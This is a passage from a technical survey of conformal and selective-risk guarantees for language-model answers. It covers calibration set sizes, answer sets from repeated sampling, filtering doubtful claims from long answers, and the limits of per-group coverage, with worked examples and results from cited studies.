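These counts include only accepted answers, so the calibration set must be larger. If the system answers 20% of questions, the builder needs about 1,500 labelled questions to certify an error rate of at most 1%, and about 150,000 to certify at most 0.01%. Searching for a threshold can also increase the number of accepted answers needed. If the builder divides δ equally among ten thresholds, certifying at most 1% takes 528 accepted answers without an error instead of 299.

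The Hoeffding bound is far more expensive. It needs 600 accepted answers without an error to certify 5%, and 14,979 to certify 1%.

Each error raises the number of accepted answers needed to certify a 1% limit, to 473 with one error and 913 with four. A system can fail this test even if its true selective risk is well below the limit. At a true risk of 0.5%, it has only about a 22% chance of getting 299 answers right in a row. With about 2,100 accepted answers, its chance of passing rises to roughly 80%.

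Conformal risk control needs fewer calibration questions because its guarantee is weaker. It can meet a 1% limit on joint error with 99 calibration questions if the system makes no errors on them, but that limit holds only on average over calibration sets.

At the strictest limits, the grader's accuracy may matter more than the model's. If a grader marks one correct answer in 1,000 as wrong, it will report about 30 errors among 29,956 correct answers. The builder then has almost no chance of certifying a limit of 0.01%, however accurate the model is.

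## Guarantees for short free-text answers

Withholding answers that fall below a confidence threshold works for free text as well as for multiple choice, provided a grader can label the calibration answers. Prediction sets are harder to adapt. The basic method scores every possible answer, which is impossible for free text. Many wordings can also be right, so the probability of the reference wording is a poor guide to whether the model can answer correctly. Finally, the model may never produce a right answer.

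Most methods sample several answers from the model and use them as the list of options. A grader then decides which answers match the reference. This deals with the first two problems but not the third. The methods differ mainly in what they guarantee when every sample is wrong.

### Building a set one sample at a time

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set as follows:

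1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Drop it if its quality score is below a first setting. The score is the answer's probability, adjusted for length.
3. Drop it if its wording overlaps too much with an answer already in the set. A second setting fixes how much is too much.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set and calculate a confidence score for the whole set. Stop if this score reaches a third setting.
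5. Repeat until the system stops or has drawn 20 samples.

Suppose the minimum quality is 0.05 and the system stops when the qualities in the set add up to 0.8. A user asks when a railway station opened. The model's first sample is "1874", with a quality of 0.5, and the system keeps it. The system drops the second sample, "in 1874", because it is a near-duplicate, and the third, "1902", because its quality is 0.02. The fourth, "1876", has a quality of 0.35, which brings the total to 0.85, so the system stops and shows the user "1874" and "1876".

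If each sample were independently right with a known probability p, the system would not need such a score. The chance that all k samples are wrong is (1 − p)^k, so with p = 30%, seven samples would give at least 90% coverage. In practice p is unknown and varies by question, so the system needs evidence from the samples.

The three settings affect one another. For example, a stricter quality filter removes some right answers, so the system may have to sample for longer. Quach and colleagues therefore calibrate the settings together, using *Learn then Test*. Their method uses one part of the labelled data to find the combinations of settings with the best trade-offs between coverage and efficiency, and ranks them from most to least likely to meet the target. It then uses fixed-sequence testing to certify combinations on a separate part of the data. The system uses the certified combination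 that best balances small sets and few wasted samples. If no combination passes, the method returns none.

The answer set contains an acceptable answer for at least the target share of new questions, with a chosen level of confidence over random draws of the calibration set. This guarantee requires questions drawn independently from one source, so it does not cover successive turns of a conversation.

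Quach and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B, and on news summaries and chest X-ray reports with other models. Over 100 trials, the average miss rate stayed within the limit. On TriviaQA, sets were less than half as large when sampling stopped according to answer quality as when it stopped after a fixed number of samples, averaged over targets.

An answer counts as acceptable if the grader accepts it. The guarantee still holds if the grader is too strict, because true coverage is then higher than measured, but not if it is too lenient. In one example, the grader accepted an X-ray report that put scarring in the wrong lung, because the grader's labels did not distinguish left from right.

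Two later methods are more efficient. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024) introduces SCOPE-Gen, which calibrates each filter separately and needs fewer checks by the grader. This matters most when the grader is a human expert. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025), Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues instead predict how many samples a question needs before one is acceptable. They tested this on math word problems and on programming, where a set can count as valid if at least one program in it passes every test case.

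### When every sample is wrong

If a builder samples 20 answers to each of 1,000 calibration questions and a correct answer appears for 850 of them, keeping all 20 samples gives 85% coverage. A filter can only remove answers, so no score or threshold can raise coverage to 90%.

Even a target of 80% lets the filter lose few right answers. The formula for conformal risk control allows the system at most 199 misses, because (199 + 1)/1,001 is just under 20%. Sampling has already failed on 150 questions, so the filter can lose the right answer on at most 49 of the other 850, or about 6%.

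Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, measured how often sampling fails for Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA. They compared a grader that requires the answer and the reference to imply each other with one that requires a minimum similarity between them:

| Model and grader | 5 samples | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mutual implication | 17.8% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
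| 70B, mutual implication | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Under the strictest grader, the smaller model cannot quite reach 90% coverage with 20 samples, while the larger model does better with five samples. But the choice of grader matters more than either the model or the number of samples. Lowering the required similarity from 0.7 to 0.5 makes 99% coverage possible without changing any answers, so a claim of high coverage means little without a description of the grader.

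### Promises that apply only when a sample is right

Some methods, including ConU, assume that the samples always include a correct answer, or discard the calibration questions for which they don't. Their guarantee then covers only questions with a correct answer among the samples. If 85% of questions meet that condition, 90% coverage of those questions is 76.5% coverage overall. The user can't tell which questions the guarantee covers without knowing the correct answers.

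MiRD reports the two risks separately and adds them. If the filter may discard at most 10% of the right answers sampled, the bound on the overall miss rate in the example is 151/1,001 + 10%, or about 25%. The bound holds on average over calibration sets. In tests with eight models on TriviaQA, using five samples per question, the average miss rate stayed below the bound.

MiRD also keeps every calibration question when setting the filter. It scores the reference answer by the share of samples that do not match it, so a question with no right sample gets the maximum score of 1. The proof assumes that these scores are exchangeable with the score of a new question on which sampling succeeded, but they can't strictly be, because that question always scores below 1. The guarantee still holds, since the extra high scores can only loosen the filter, but they can loosen it so much that it becomes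 useless. With a 10% limit, the system in the example would keep every sample, for the same reason that repeated sampling can fail on multiple-choice questions.

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls a question matchable if the reference answer appears among the samples. The method, CAELUM, has the model reword each question five times and answer each version ten times, then groups the 50 answers by meaning. With a target of 90%, the results for Qwen3-8B were:

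| Questions | Matchable | Coverage | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Across three models and these six question sets, coverage ranged from 20.7% to 93.5% and average set size from 1.00 to 3.90. Only two of the 18 combinations reached 90% coverage. In 16 of the 18, coverage equaled the matchable share, so the filter had removed no right answers and a better filter could not have raised coverage.

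The SimpleQA sets are small even though most of them lack the correct answer. A model can repeat the same few wrong answers across 50 samples, so a small set of sampled answers is not evidence that the model can answer correctly. With multiple choice, a model with low accuracy usually gets large sets.

CAELUM's guarantee applies only to matchable questions, and only if the builder calibrates on matchable questions alone. To make the guarantee usable in a system, Azizi trains a classifier to predict from the question whether it will be matchable, then calibrates on the questions that pass. If a share ρ of the questions that pass are not matchable, coverage among all those that pass is between 1 − a − ρ and 1 − ρ, where a is the permitted miss rate. With a = 10% and ρ = 20%, coverage is between 70% and 80%.

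In tests where the classifier was usable, coverage averaged 74% on the questions it selected and 65% on all questions. This is still well short of 90%, and the improvement comes from leaving out hard questions. A larger model helped only a little, with 61.1% of questions matchable under an automatic matching rule for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for Qwen3-32B.

### Declaring a target infeasible

A system can instead refuse to promise a coverage level that its samples can't support. As Xu and colleagues note, methods based on repeated sampling can promise only coverage below the share of calibration questions with a right sample. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, turn this into an explicit check. They estimate the lowest achievable miss rate as

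calibration questions with no right sample / (n + 1),

and guarantee coverage only if the permitted miss rate is at least this high. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, give the same minimum. They keep the failed questions in the calibration set with an infinite score.

Li and colleagues tested their method with 20 samples per question on six question sets, including medical and financial ones, and five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Average coverage typically fell short of the target when the permitted miss rate was below the minimum, and matched or exceeded it when the rate was above the minimum. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but with diminishing returns.

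The check can wrongly suggest that a permitted miss rate is feasible, because the minimum is itself an estimate. In the example, the estimated minimum is 150/1,001, or 14.99%, so a permitted miss rate of 15% passes the check. However, the rule that sets the threshold requires a permitted miss rate of at least (150 + 1)/1,001, or 15.08%, so it would find no threshold at 15%.

A more serious problem is that an infeasible target can pass by luck. Suppose sampling fails on 15% of all questions and the builder permits a miss rate of 14.5%, which no filter can achieve. Nearly a third of calibration sets of 1,000 questions would still contain few enough failures to pass both the check and the threshold rule. The guarantee is therefore sound only if the permitted miss rate is above the true minimum, which the builder doesn't know. The builder can use an exact binomial bound to choose a safer target.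 With 150 failures in 1,000 calibration questions, the builder can be 95% confident that the true minimum is below about 17%.

*Conformal Language Modeling* includes this protection because it tests every setting at a chosen confidence level and returns none if the target can't be met. *SAFER* (2025) also uses *Learn then Test*, to find the smallest number of samples that meets the target. If the maximum number isn't enough, it abstains. Otherwise, it calibrates a second threshold to filter out unreliable answers.

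### Estimating the chance of an unseen answer

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, make any coverage target achievable by adding a candidate, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model did not produce. A set that includes this candidate counts as containing the right answer, whatever the answer is. They aim to use it as rarely as possible.

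Their method, CPQ, decides when to use it by estimating the missing mass, the probability that the right answer has not appeared yet. It uses the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. Suppose 20 samples fall into groups of 12, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three answers appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/20, or 15%.

CPQ uses the number of answers seen exactly twice to estimate how much another sample would help. The estimated reduction is 2 × (answers seen twice) / (samples)², which here is 2/400, or half a percentage point. CPQ stops sampling when this reduction becomes too small.

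CPQ then scores each sampled answer as 1 minus its estimated probability, and the label as 2 minus the missing mass. The label therefore enters a set only when the threshold is above 1. As the threshold rises, the label enters the sets for questions with the most missing mass first.

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with *Conformal Language Modeling* (CLM) and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the label to both. The last column is calculated from their averages:

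| Task and target | Method | Coverage, counting the label | Sets with the label | Miss rate of sets without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, 60% | CPQ | 61% | 7% | 42% |
| | CLM | 58% | 40% | 70% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 52% |
| Grade-school math, 95% | CPQ | 95% | 16% | 6% |
| | CLM | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 18% |
| Dates, 70% | CPQ | 71% | 25% | 39% |
| | CLM | 68% | 32% | 47% |
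| | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 45% |

CPQ used the label least on all three tasks. The comparison may be unfair to CLM, whose average coverage was below the target every time. CLM's original guarantee should make that rare, so the adapted version probably doesn't preserve the guarantee.

CPQ's guarantee requires only that the questions be exchangeable, and it holds even if the estimate of the missing mass is poor. But it applies to sets that may contain the label "everything else", which is close to counting every abstention as a success. It doesn't limit how often the sets without that label are wrong. On the date questions, coverage was 71%, but 39% of the sets without the label missed the right answer.

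The missing-mass estimate measures how likely the model's next answer is to be new. This equals the chance that the correct answer is still unseen only if the model's answers follow the true distribution. If a model repeats the same wrong answer 20 times, no answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the correct answer has not appeared.

Azizi's tests suggest this matters in practice. Across 29 combinations of model and question set, the Good–Turing estimate predicted whether the right answer was missing from the samples with an AUROC of only 0.55. A measure of how much the answers to each rewording varied reached 0.70, and a trained detector reached 0.78. The detector abstained on 46% of questions, compared with 85% for CPQ's calibration step, although CPQ's step overshot the 90% target by more. Only 57% of the detector's abstentions were on questions where no sample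 was right.

### When a set of answers is useful

A set of answers is most useful when the reader can easily check the answers in it. A programmer can run five candidate programs against the tests and keep one that passes. Someone who needs the date of an event can check two candidate dates more easily than search from scratch.

A set can also show that the question was ambiguous. Azizi gives the example of South Africa's capital, which has three valid answers depending on the branch of government. The reader learns more from a set with all three than from any one of them.

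A set of answers is much less useful if the reader can't tell which one is right. In one of Quach and colleagues' examples, the system returned eight similar summaries of a news story about boat debris found off Oregon. The grader accepted only the last, which had the second-lowest quality score. The set contained an acceptable summary, as intended, but a reader who trusted the scores would have picked a wrong one. Summaries like these also mix correct and incorrect claims, which a single label for the whole text can't distinguish.

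A reader can always take the highest-confidence answer from a set, which is why Li and colleagues argue that sets lose nothing compared with single answers. But the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to that choice, so a system that has to act on one answer needs a limit on selective risk instead.

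## Guarantees for long answers by removing doubtful claims

A biography or medical advice can be mostly right and still contain a false sentence. Withholding the whole text would waste the correct parts, and returning a set of eight biographies would be little help to someone who wants one. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead remove the doubtful claims and use conformal prediction to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that all the remaining claims are true.

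A vague statement can serve as a kind of prediction set. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every birthplace in Kentucky, and it is true if the real birthplace is one of them. Removing claims makes an answer vaguer, so it covers more possibilities, and an answer with no claims covers every possibility. A method that limits how often a set misses the truth can therefore limit how often a filtered answer contains an error.

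### Filtering one claim at a time

The method, called conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. The model answers each calibration question, and a language model splits each answer into short claims that someone could check separately.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a confidence score, and a grader labels it true or false.
3. For each answer, the builder finds the lowest threshold at which all the surviving claims are true. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
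4. The builder sorts these thresholds and takes the conformal quantile, just as for prediction sets.
5. For a new question, the system splits and scores the answer in the same way and removes every claim that does not score above the threshold.
6. A language model merges the remaining claims into readable text.

Suppose a model writes this biography of an invented engineer:

| Claim | Score | True? |
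|---|---|---|
| She was a Scottish engineer | 0.95 | Yes |
| She designed railway bridges | 0.88 | Yes |
| She was born in 1871 | 0.70 | No |
| She studied in Glasgow | 0.60 | Yes |
| She won a medal in 1904 | 0.35 | No |

If this biography is in the calibration set, its threshold is 0.70. The filter has to remove the birth year and every claim with a lower score, including the true claim about Glasgow.

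Now suppose the biography answers a new question, and the builder has 99 other biographies for calibration. If their thresholds in 80th, 90th and 95th place are 0.65, 0.82 and 0.96, the results are:

| Target | Threshold | Claims kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.65 | First three | The wrong birth year remains |
| 90% | 0.82 | First two | Everything left is true |
| 95% | 0.96 | None | The answer is empty and counts as true |

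The proof is the rank argument again, applied to the lowest safe threshold of each answer.

### What the guarantee promises

With a 90% target, the probability that every remaining claim in an answer is true is at least 90%, averaged over questions and calibration sets. The guarantee applies to whole answers, not to the share of claims that are true, so an answer that fails may contain one false claim or many.

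An empty answer counts as true, so the guarantee, like a limit on joint error, doesn't bound the error rate among non-empty answers. If the target is 95% and only 10% of answers keep any claims, up to half of those could contain a false claim.

The guarantee is also unusually sensitive to the grader, because one wrong label can change the verdict on a whole answer. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of true claims will wrongly flag an error in about 18% of answers that consist of ten true claims, which makes the threshold stricter than necessary.

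The guarantee covers only the list of claims. It extends to the merged text only if the model that merges the claims adds nothing and leaves nothing out. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list next to the text so that users can check one against the other.

They tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 biographies, 50 questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and 50 math problems from MATH, and labelled the claims themselves. The best practical score was frequency, which counts how many of five alternative answers support a claim. About a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% by removing roughly half of the claims. On NQ, it raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims. On MATH, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth.

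Over 1,000 random splits, the average share of error-free answers was close to the target. The standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points, partly because each half of the data had only 25 answers.

The filtered texts can be very short. A biography of a Romanian political activist shrank to his occupation, region of origin, and years of birth and death. For a Colombian high jumper, the output was a statement of uncertainty about the details and a recommendation to use a search engine.

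Mohri and Hashimoto also proved a version of the guarantee that allows some claims to be false, such as up to 30% of the claims in a biography. This version let the system keep only slightly more text.

### Letting the promise vary with the question

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) argue that filtering to a fixed target often removes too much. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often a person needs a shingles vaccine, the filter deleted nearly the whole answer at a 90% target but kept nearly all of it at a 63% target.

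The method chooses the level for each question and reports it with the answer. The builder sets a goal, such as keeping at least 70% of the claims, and uses separate labelled questions to learn the highest level that is likely to meet that goal.

A single quantile doesn't work when questions have different promised levels, so Cherian and colleagues use quantile regression, which predicts an answer's lowest safe threshold from features of the question and answer. During fitting, the penalty per unit of error is the promised level if the prediction is too low, and 1 minus that level if it is too high. At 90%, the penalty for predicting too low is nine times the penalty for predicting too high, so the fitted threshold is cautious. At 63%, it is less than twice as large, so the threshold can be looser.

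The promised levels have to be calibrated, so that among answers with a promised level of 70% to 75%, for example, 70% to 75% are free of false claims. The method guarantees this for ranges that the builder specifies in advance. In tests on medical questions, with 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing in each split, the promised levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual share of answers free of false claims. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

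This doesn't make the answers more accurate. An answer about a vaccine with a 63% guarantee still has a 37% chance of containing at least one false claim. The method suits readers who see the number and can check the text, but it would be a poor choice for a system that hides the number or acts on the answer automatically.

Cherian and colleagues also train the scorer, combining four existing scores and adjusting their weights to keep as many claims as possible after filtering. They simulate calibration during training and calculate how a small change in the weights would move the threshold. At a fixed 90% target, the trained score still removed most claims, keeping 39% on average, compared with 24% for frequency alone.

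GPT-3.5 labelled the medical claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a language model had also written, so the labels are less reliable than Mohri and Hashimoto's. In a second experiment, on 8,516 biographies, the scores were worse at separating true claims from false ones, so Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography in their main results. With a single fixed threshold, error rates varied with the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page. Thresholds that depended on popularity evened out the error rates by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

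### Keeping a reasoning step with the steps it depends on

Filtering claims separately works poorly for a chain of reasoning because it can remove a step that a later one depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about points on a straight line. The model writes two expressions for the slope, sets them equal and correctly finds that p = 8, but later makes an arithmetic mistake in calculating q. The ordinary filter removes the mistake and also the second expression for the slope. The next step still refers to setting "these" equal, so the reader can't tell what "these" are.

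Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality, which means that each step must follow from the earlier steps, the question and accepted background knowledge. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which steps each step depends on.
2. For each possible threshold, the system removes the steps that are too risky, and then any step that has lost one it depends on.
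3. For each calibration answer, the builder finds the risk level at which the remaining steps first stop being coherent and correct.
4. The conformal quantile of these levels sets the threshold for new answers.

The system has to remove the unsupported steps before calibration. If it applies the ordinary filter first and removes those steps afterwards, the answers tend to be correct more often than the target requires and lose more text than necessary.

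On the MATH problems, the method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality and nearly 90% at 85%. With a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

A partial solution can still be a useful starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the steps left after filtering back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% for the original answers to 10%. Doing the same with steps from the ordinary filter lowered it only to 26%.

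The need for a dependency graph limits where the method applies. GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long solutions. For biographies, its graphs made no sense and contained circular dependencies, because facts about a person's life don't generally follow from one another. Ordinary claim filtering suits biographies better.

Strict targets also remove many true claims from reasoning answers. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that at targets above 90%, coherent filtering with hand-designed scores can remove up to 60% of the true claims. They train a simple scorer to keep more of them. Because the filter's yes-or-no decisions provide no useful gradient, they use smooth approximations during training and restore the original rules afterwards. At targets between 90% and 99%, the trained scorer kept up to 141% more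 claims than frequency-based scores on MATH and up to 61% more on FELM, a mixed set of reasoning and knowledge questions.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar idea to scientific text while the model is still writing it. Each new step must obey physical laws and follow from the steps already verified. If a check fails, the model returns to the verified steps and tries a different continuation. On PhyX, a set of physics problems, the paper reports that 91.7% of the reasoning was scientifically valid and that, at a 90% target, the system kept 80% of claims, compared with 65% for ordinary filtering.

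Only 50.1% of the final answers on PhyX were correct, so valid steps are not enough to solve a problem. The results also need replication because some are hard to reconcile. A version without the dependency graph scored higher than the full system on accuracy (53.1%) and validity (92.1%). The full system also reportedly needed less computation than that version, even though it had an extra component.

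### How much useful text is left

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine the method in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model is given reference documents to answer from. RAG reduces false claims but doesn't eliminate them. To isolate the effect of filtering, the researchers assume that the system always finds the right document.

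They use three datasets:

- FActScore asks for biographies of 601 people, with each person's Wikipedia page as the reference;
- MATH comes with background material that GPT-5 nano wrote;
- NQ comes with a long human-selected answer as the reference.

The usual measure of success, the share of answers with no false claims, rewards a filter for deleting everything. Chen and colleagues add four measures that show what this costs:

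| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Non-empty rate | Answers that keep at least one claim |
| Non-vacuous factuality | Non-empty answers in which every claim is true |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to answer the question |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, where the unfiltered answer had enough information |

The last measure separates damage done by the filter from weaknesses in the original answer. A filter can't add missing facts, so facts the model never supplied shouldn't count against the filter.

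Chen and colleagues found that at high targets, every scoring method kept only a limited share of the true claims, and many answers became empty. Two smaller studies put numbers on this problem. In Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, GPT-6 Luna decides for itself whether to search for more documents before it answers. The filter scores each claim by how closely it matches a retrieved passage and how closely that passage matches the search query. The results for two of the three question sets were:

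| Target | NQ: non-empty answers | NQ: claims kept | NQ: non-empty answers without errors | TriviaQA: non-empty answers | TriviaQA: claims kept | TriviaQA: non-empty answers without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

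On NQ, the 95% target left five out of six questions with no answer. The filter made the remaining answers more reliable, but 11% of them still contained an unsupported claim, more than the 5% a user might expect from the target.

Some of the text was lost because the calibration sets were tiny. Each had 30 questions, so the 95% target used the highest of the 30 thresholds, and a single wrong claim given high confidence could empty most of the answers. Larger calibration sets would probably preserve somewhat more text. GPT-6 Luna also judged its own claims, which makes the error rates less certain.

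The share of answers free of unsupported claims can mislead because empty answers count towards it. In an earlier experiment on NQ, reported in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), GPT-4o-mini appeared to exceed a 95% target, with 96.4% of answers free of unsupported claims. But only 9.7% of the answers had any content. The paper reports that 72% of these were fully supported, but this averages the rates from 100 random splits, each with only about three non-empty answers. Pooling the answers gives about 63%, because if 3.6% of all answers contained an unsupported claim and 9.7% were non-empty, about 37% of the non-empty answers contained one.

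### Small models as scorers

Better scores would reduce these losses, but Chen and colleagues found that larger models don't reliably produce better scores. Filtering with scores from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model left enough information to answer the question about as often as filtering with scores from the 32-billion-parameter version. Larger Llama models did better than smaller ones, but SmolLM2 models showed no consistent pattern.

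How the builder asks for a score also matters. Numerical scores worked better than true-or-false judgments, and averaging five responses helped. Giving the scorer the reference document let the filter keep more true claims. Asking the scorer to reason step by step or highlight evidence did not consistently help.

An entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another, can score each claim against the reference document with far less computation than a language model. On FActScore, a DeBERTa-based entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models that Chen and colleagues used as scorers. On MATH, the language models kept more of the true claims, perhaps because checking a calculation takes more than comparing two texts.

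Chen and colleagues say that the small model needs less than a hundredth of the computation. They estimate that a single call to gpt-oss-20b takes about 29 times as much computation as a call to the small model, compared with 67 times for Qwen3-8B and 300 times for DeepSeek-R1. Generating five responses, as they do with other scorers in several experiments, would raise the figure for gpt-oss-20b to almost 150. The reduction is large in any case, since the system has to score every claim in every answer.

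GPT-5 nano labelled the claims in these experiments. On a sample of 200, it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (73%). That level of agreement is a weak basis for guaranteeing that every claim in a long answer is true.

### When false claims differ from those used for calibration

Chen and colleagues also tested calibration on answers unlike those the system has to filter. They set thresholds for three small open models using the 50 GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled for each dataset. For comparison, they calibrated on 50 questions answered by the same model that wrote the test answers.

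With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free answers often fell below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the shortfall was largest on MATH. Some entailment scorers still met the target with this model, but only by removing many more true claims, and they performed less well with Llama 3.2 3B. People labelled the GPT-4 examples, while GPT-5 nano labelled the other claims, so some of the shortfall may come from the change of grader. Either way, a builder who replaces the model would have to recalibrate.

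In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, but left the calibration answers unchanged. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims and kept only those it classified as ones it might have produced itself. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as more claims were replaced, and on MATH even 10% was enough to cause a rapid drop. Setting a much higher target could raise the share again, but would also remove many true claims.

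This test is severe because the filter has to catch every inserted false claim for the answer to count as correct, and those claims were designed to be convincing. If an answer has five true claims and each has a 10% chance of being replaced with a false one, there is a 41% chance that at least one is replaced. If each has a 25% chance, this rises to 76%. Ordinary use may be much less hostile, but a retrieved document that contains misinformation could have a similar effect.

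The obvious remedy is to add such claims to the calibration set too. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing 25% of the true claims in the test answers and 10%, 25% or 50% of those in the calibration answers. At 10%, the share of error-free answers remained well below the target. At 25%, it returned to about the target, and at 50% the filter became stricter still. The builder therefore has to know roughly how many false claims to expect, or assume too many and lose more text.

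Even when the proportions matched, far more answers became empty than when neither set contained inserted claims, and the loss was worst on MATH. The scorers often scored the inserted claims as high as true ones, so a threshold strict enough to remove the false claims also removed many true ones.

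## Guarantees that hold on average but fail for some kinds of question

Most of the guarantees described so far are marginal, which means they hold on average over all questions. A system can meet a marginal guarantee and still be wrong far more often on some kinds of question than the average suggests. In this invented case, it answers both common and rare questions:

| Questions | Share of answers | Selective risk | Errors per 1,000 answers |
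|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 2% | 16 |
| Rare | 20% | 22% | 44 |
| All | 100% | 6% | 60 |

The system meets a 10% limit on selective risk, but someone who asks only rare questions gets a wrong answer more than a fifth of the time. If half of the answers were to rare questions, selective risk would be 12%, with no change in the model or the threshold. (A builder who knows the new mix can reweight the calibration questions to allow for it.)

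A single threshold causes this problem when answers with the same confidence score are more likely to be correct for some kinds of question than for others. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the average.

### Why no method can cover every individual question

A conditional guarantee holds within each group of questions or, in its strictest form, for each individual question. With a 90% target, the strictest form requires every question's prediction set to have at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

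Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual question without assumptions about the data. For numerical predictions, the intervals would have to be infinitely long. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* extends the result to questions with a fixed list of options. Each option must have at least a 90% chance of being in the set, so sets for four-option questions must contain at least 3.6 options on average. A system could achieve the same coverage and average set size by ignoring the question and including each option with 90% probability.

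The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Suppose that, for some question, the method leaves option D out of the set more than 10% of the time.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the first only in that D is the right answer to this question and to nearly identical ones.
3. These questions are so rare that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them. The builder therefore sees the same data in both worlds, and the method leaves D out equally often.
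4. In the second world D is right, so coverage for this question is below 90%.

The proof assumes that the exact question has no chance of recurring. If many users ask the same question, the builder can calibrate on those repeats alone. But the result barely changes for a question that makes up one in a million of those asked. A calibration set of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including it, so the method must still keep each option at least 89.9% of the time.

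The same argument applies to abstention. If a system had to keep the chance of a wrong answer below 5% for each question separately, it could answer any given rare question only about 5% of the time, because the calibration data can't rule out that its answer is wrong.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group with 10% of the population, that group still has 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better, and the resulting prediction intervals are usually very wide.

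This result depends on "every" including arbitrary collections of people with nothing in common. Useful guarantees are possible if the builder names a limited number of groups in advance.

### Separate thresholds for named groups

The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each group separately. When a medical question arrives, the system compares that question's scores only with those of medical questions in the calibration set, so the rank argument applies within each group. Lei and Wasserman explain that this is possible because a group, unlike a single question, appears repeatedly in the data.

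The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration data. Dividing 1,000 calibration questions equally among ten groups leaves only 100 for each, so coverage within a group commonly varies by up to about five percentage points either side of a 90% target, compared with less than two when all 1,000 questions are used together.

Limits on selective risk also require more data when they must hold for each group. With a Bonferroni correction, certifying a 5% limit for ten groups at once with 95% confidence takes at least 104 accepted answers per group, all correct, or 1,040 in total, compared with 59 for a single limit on the average.

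When questions have no natural groups, a developer can group them by an estimate of how likely the model is to be right, as *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) does. Finer groups bring the guarantee closer to holding for each individual question, but they leave fewer calibration examples in each group, which leads to larger prediction sets.

Separate thresholds also tend to make answer rates unequal. To reduce the error rate on rare questions in the example from 22% to 6%, the system might have to decline most of those questions.

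### Groups that overlap

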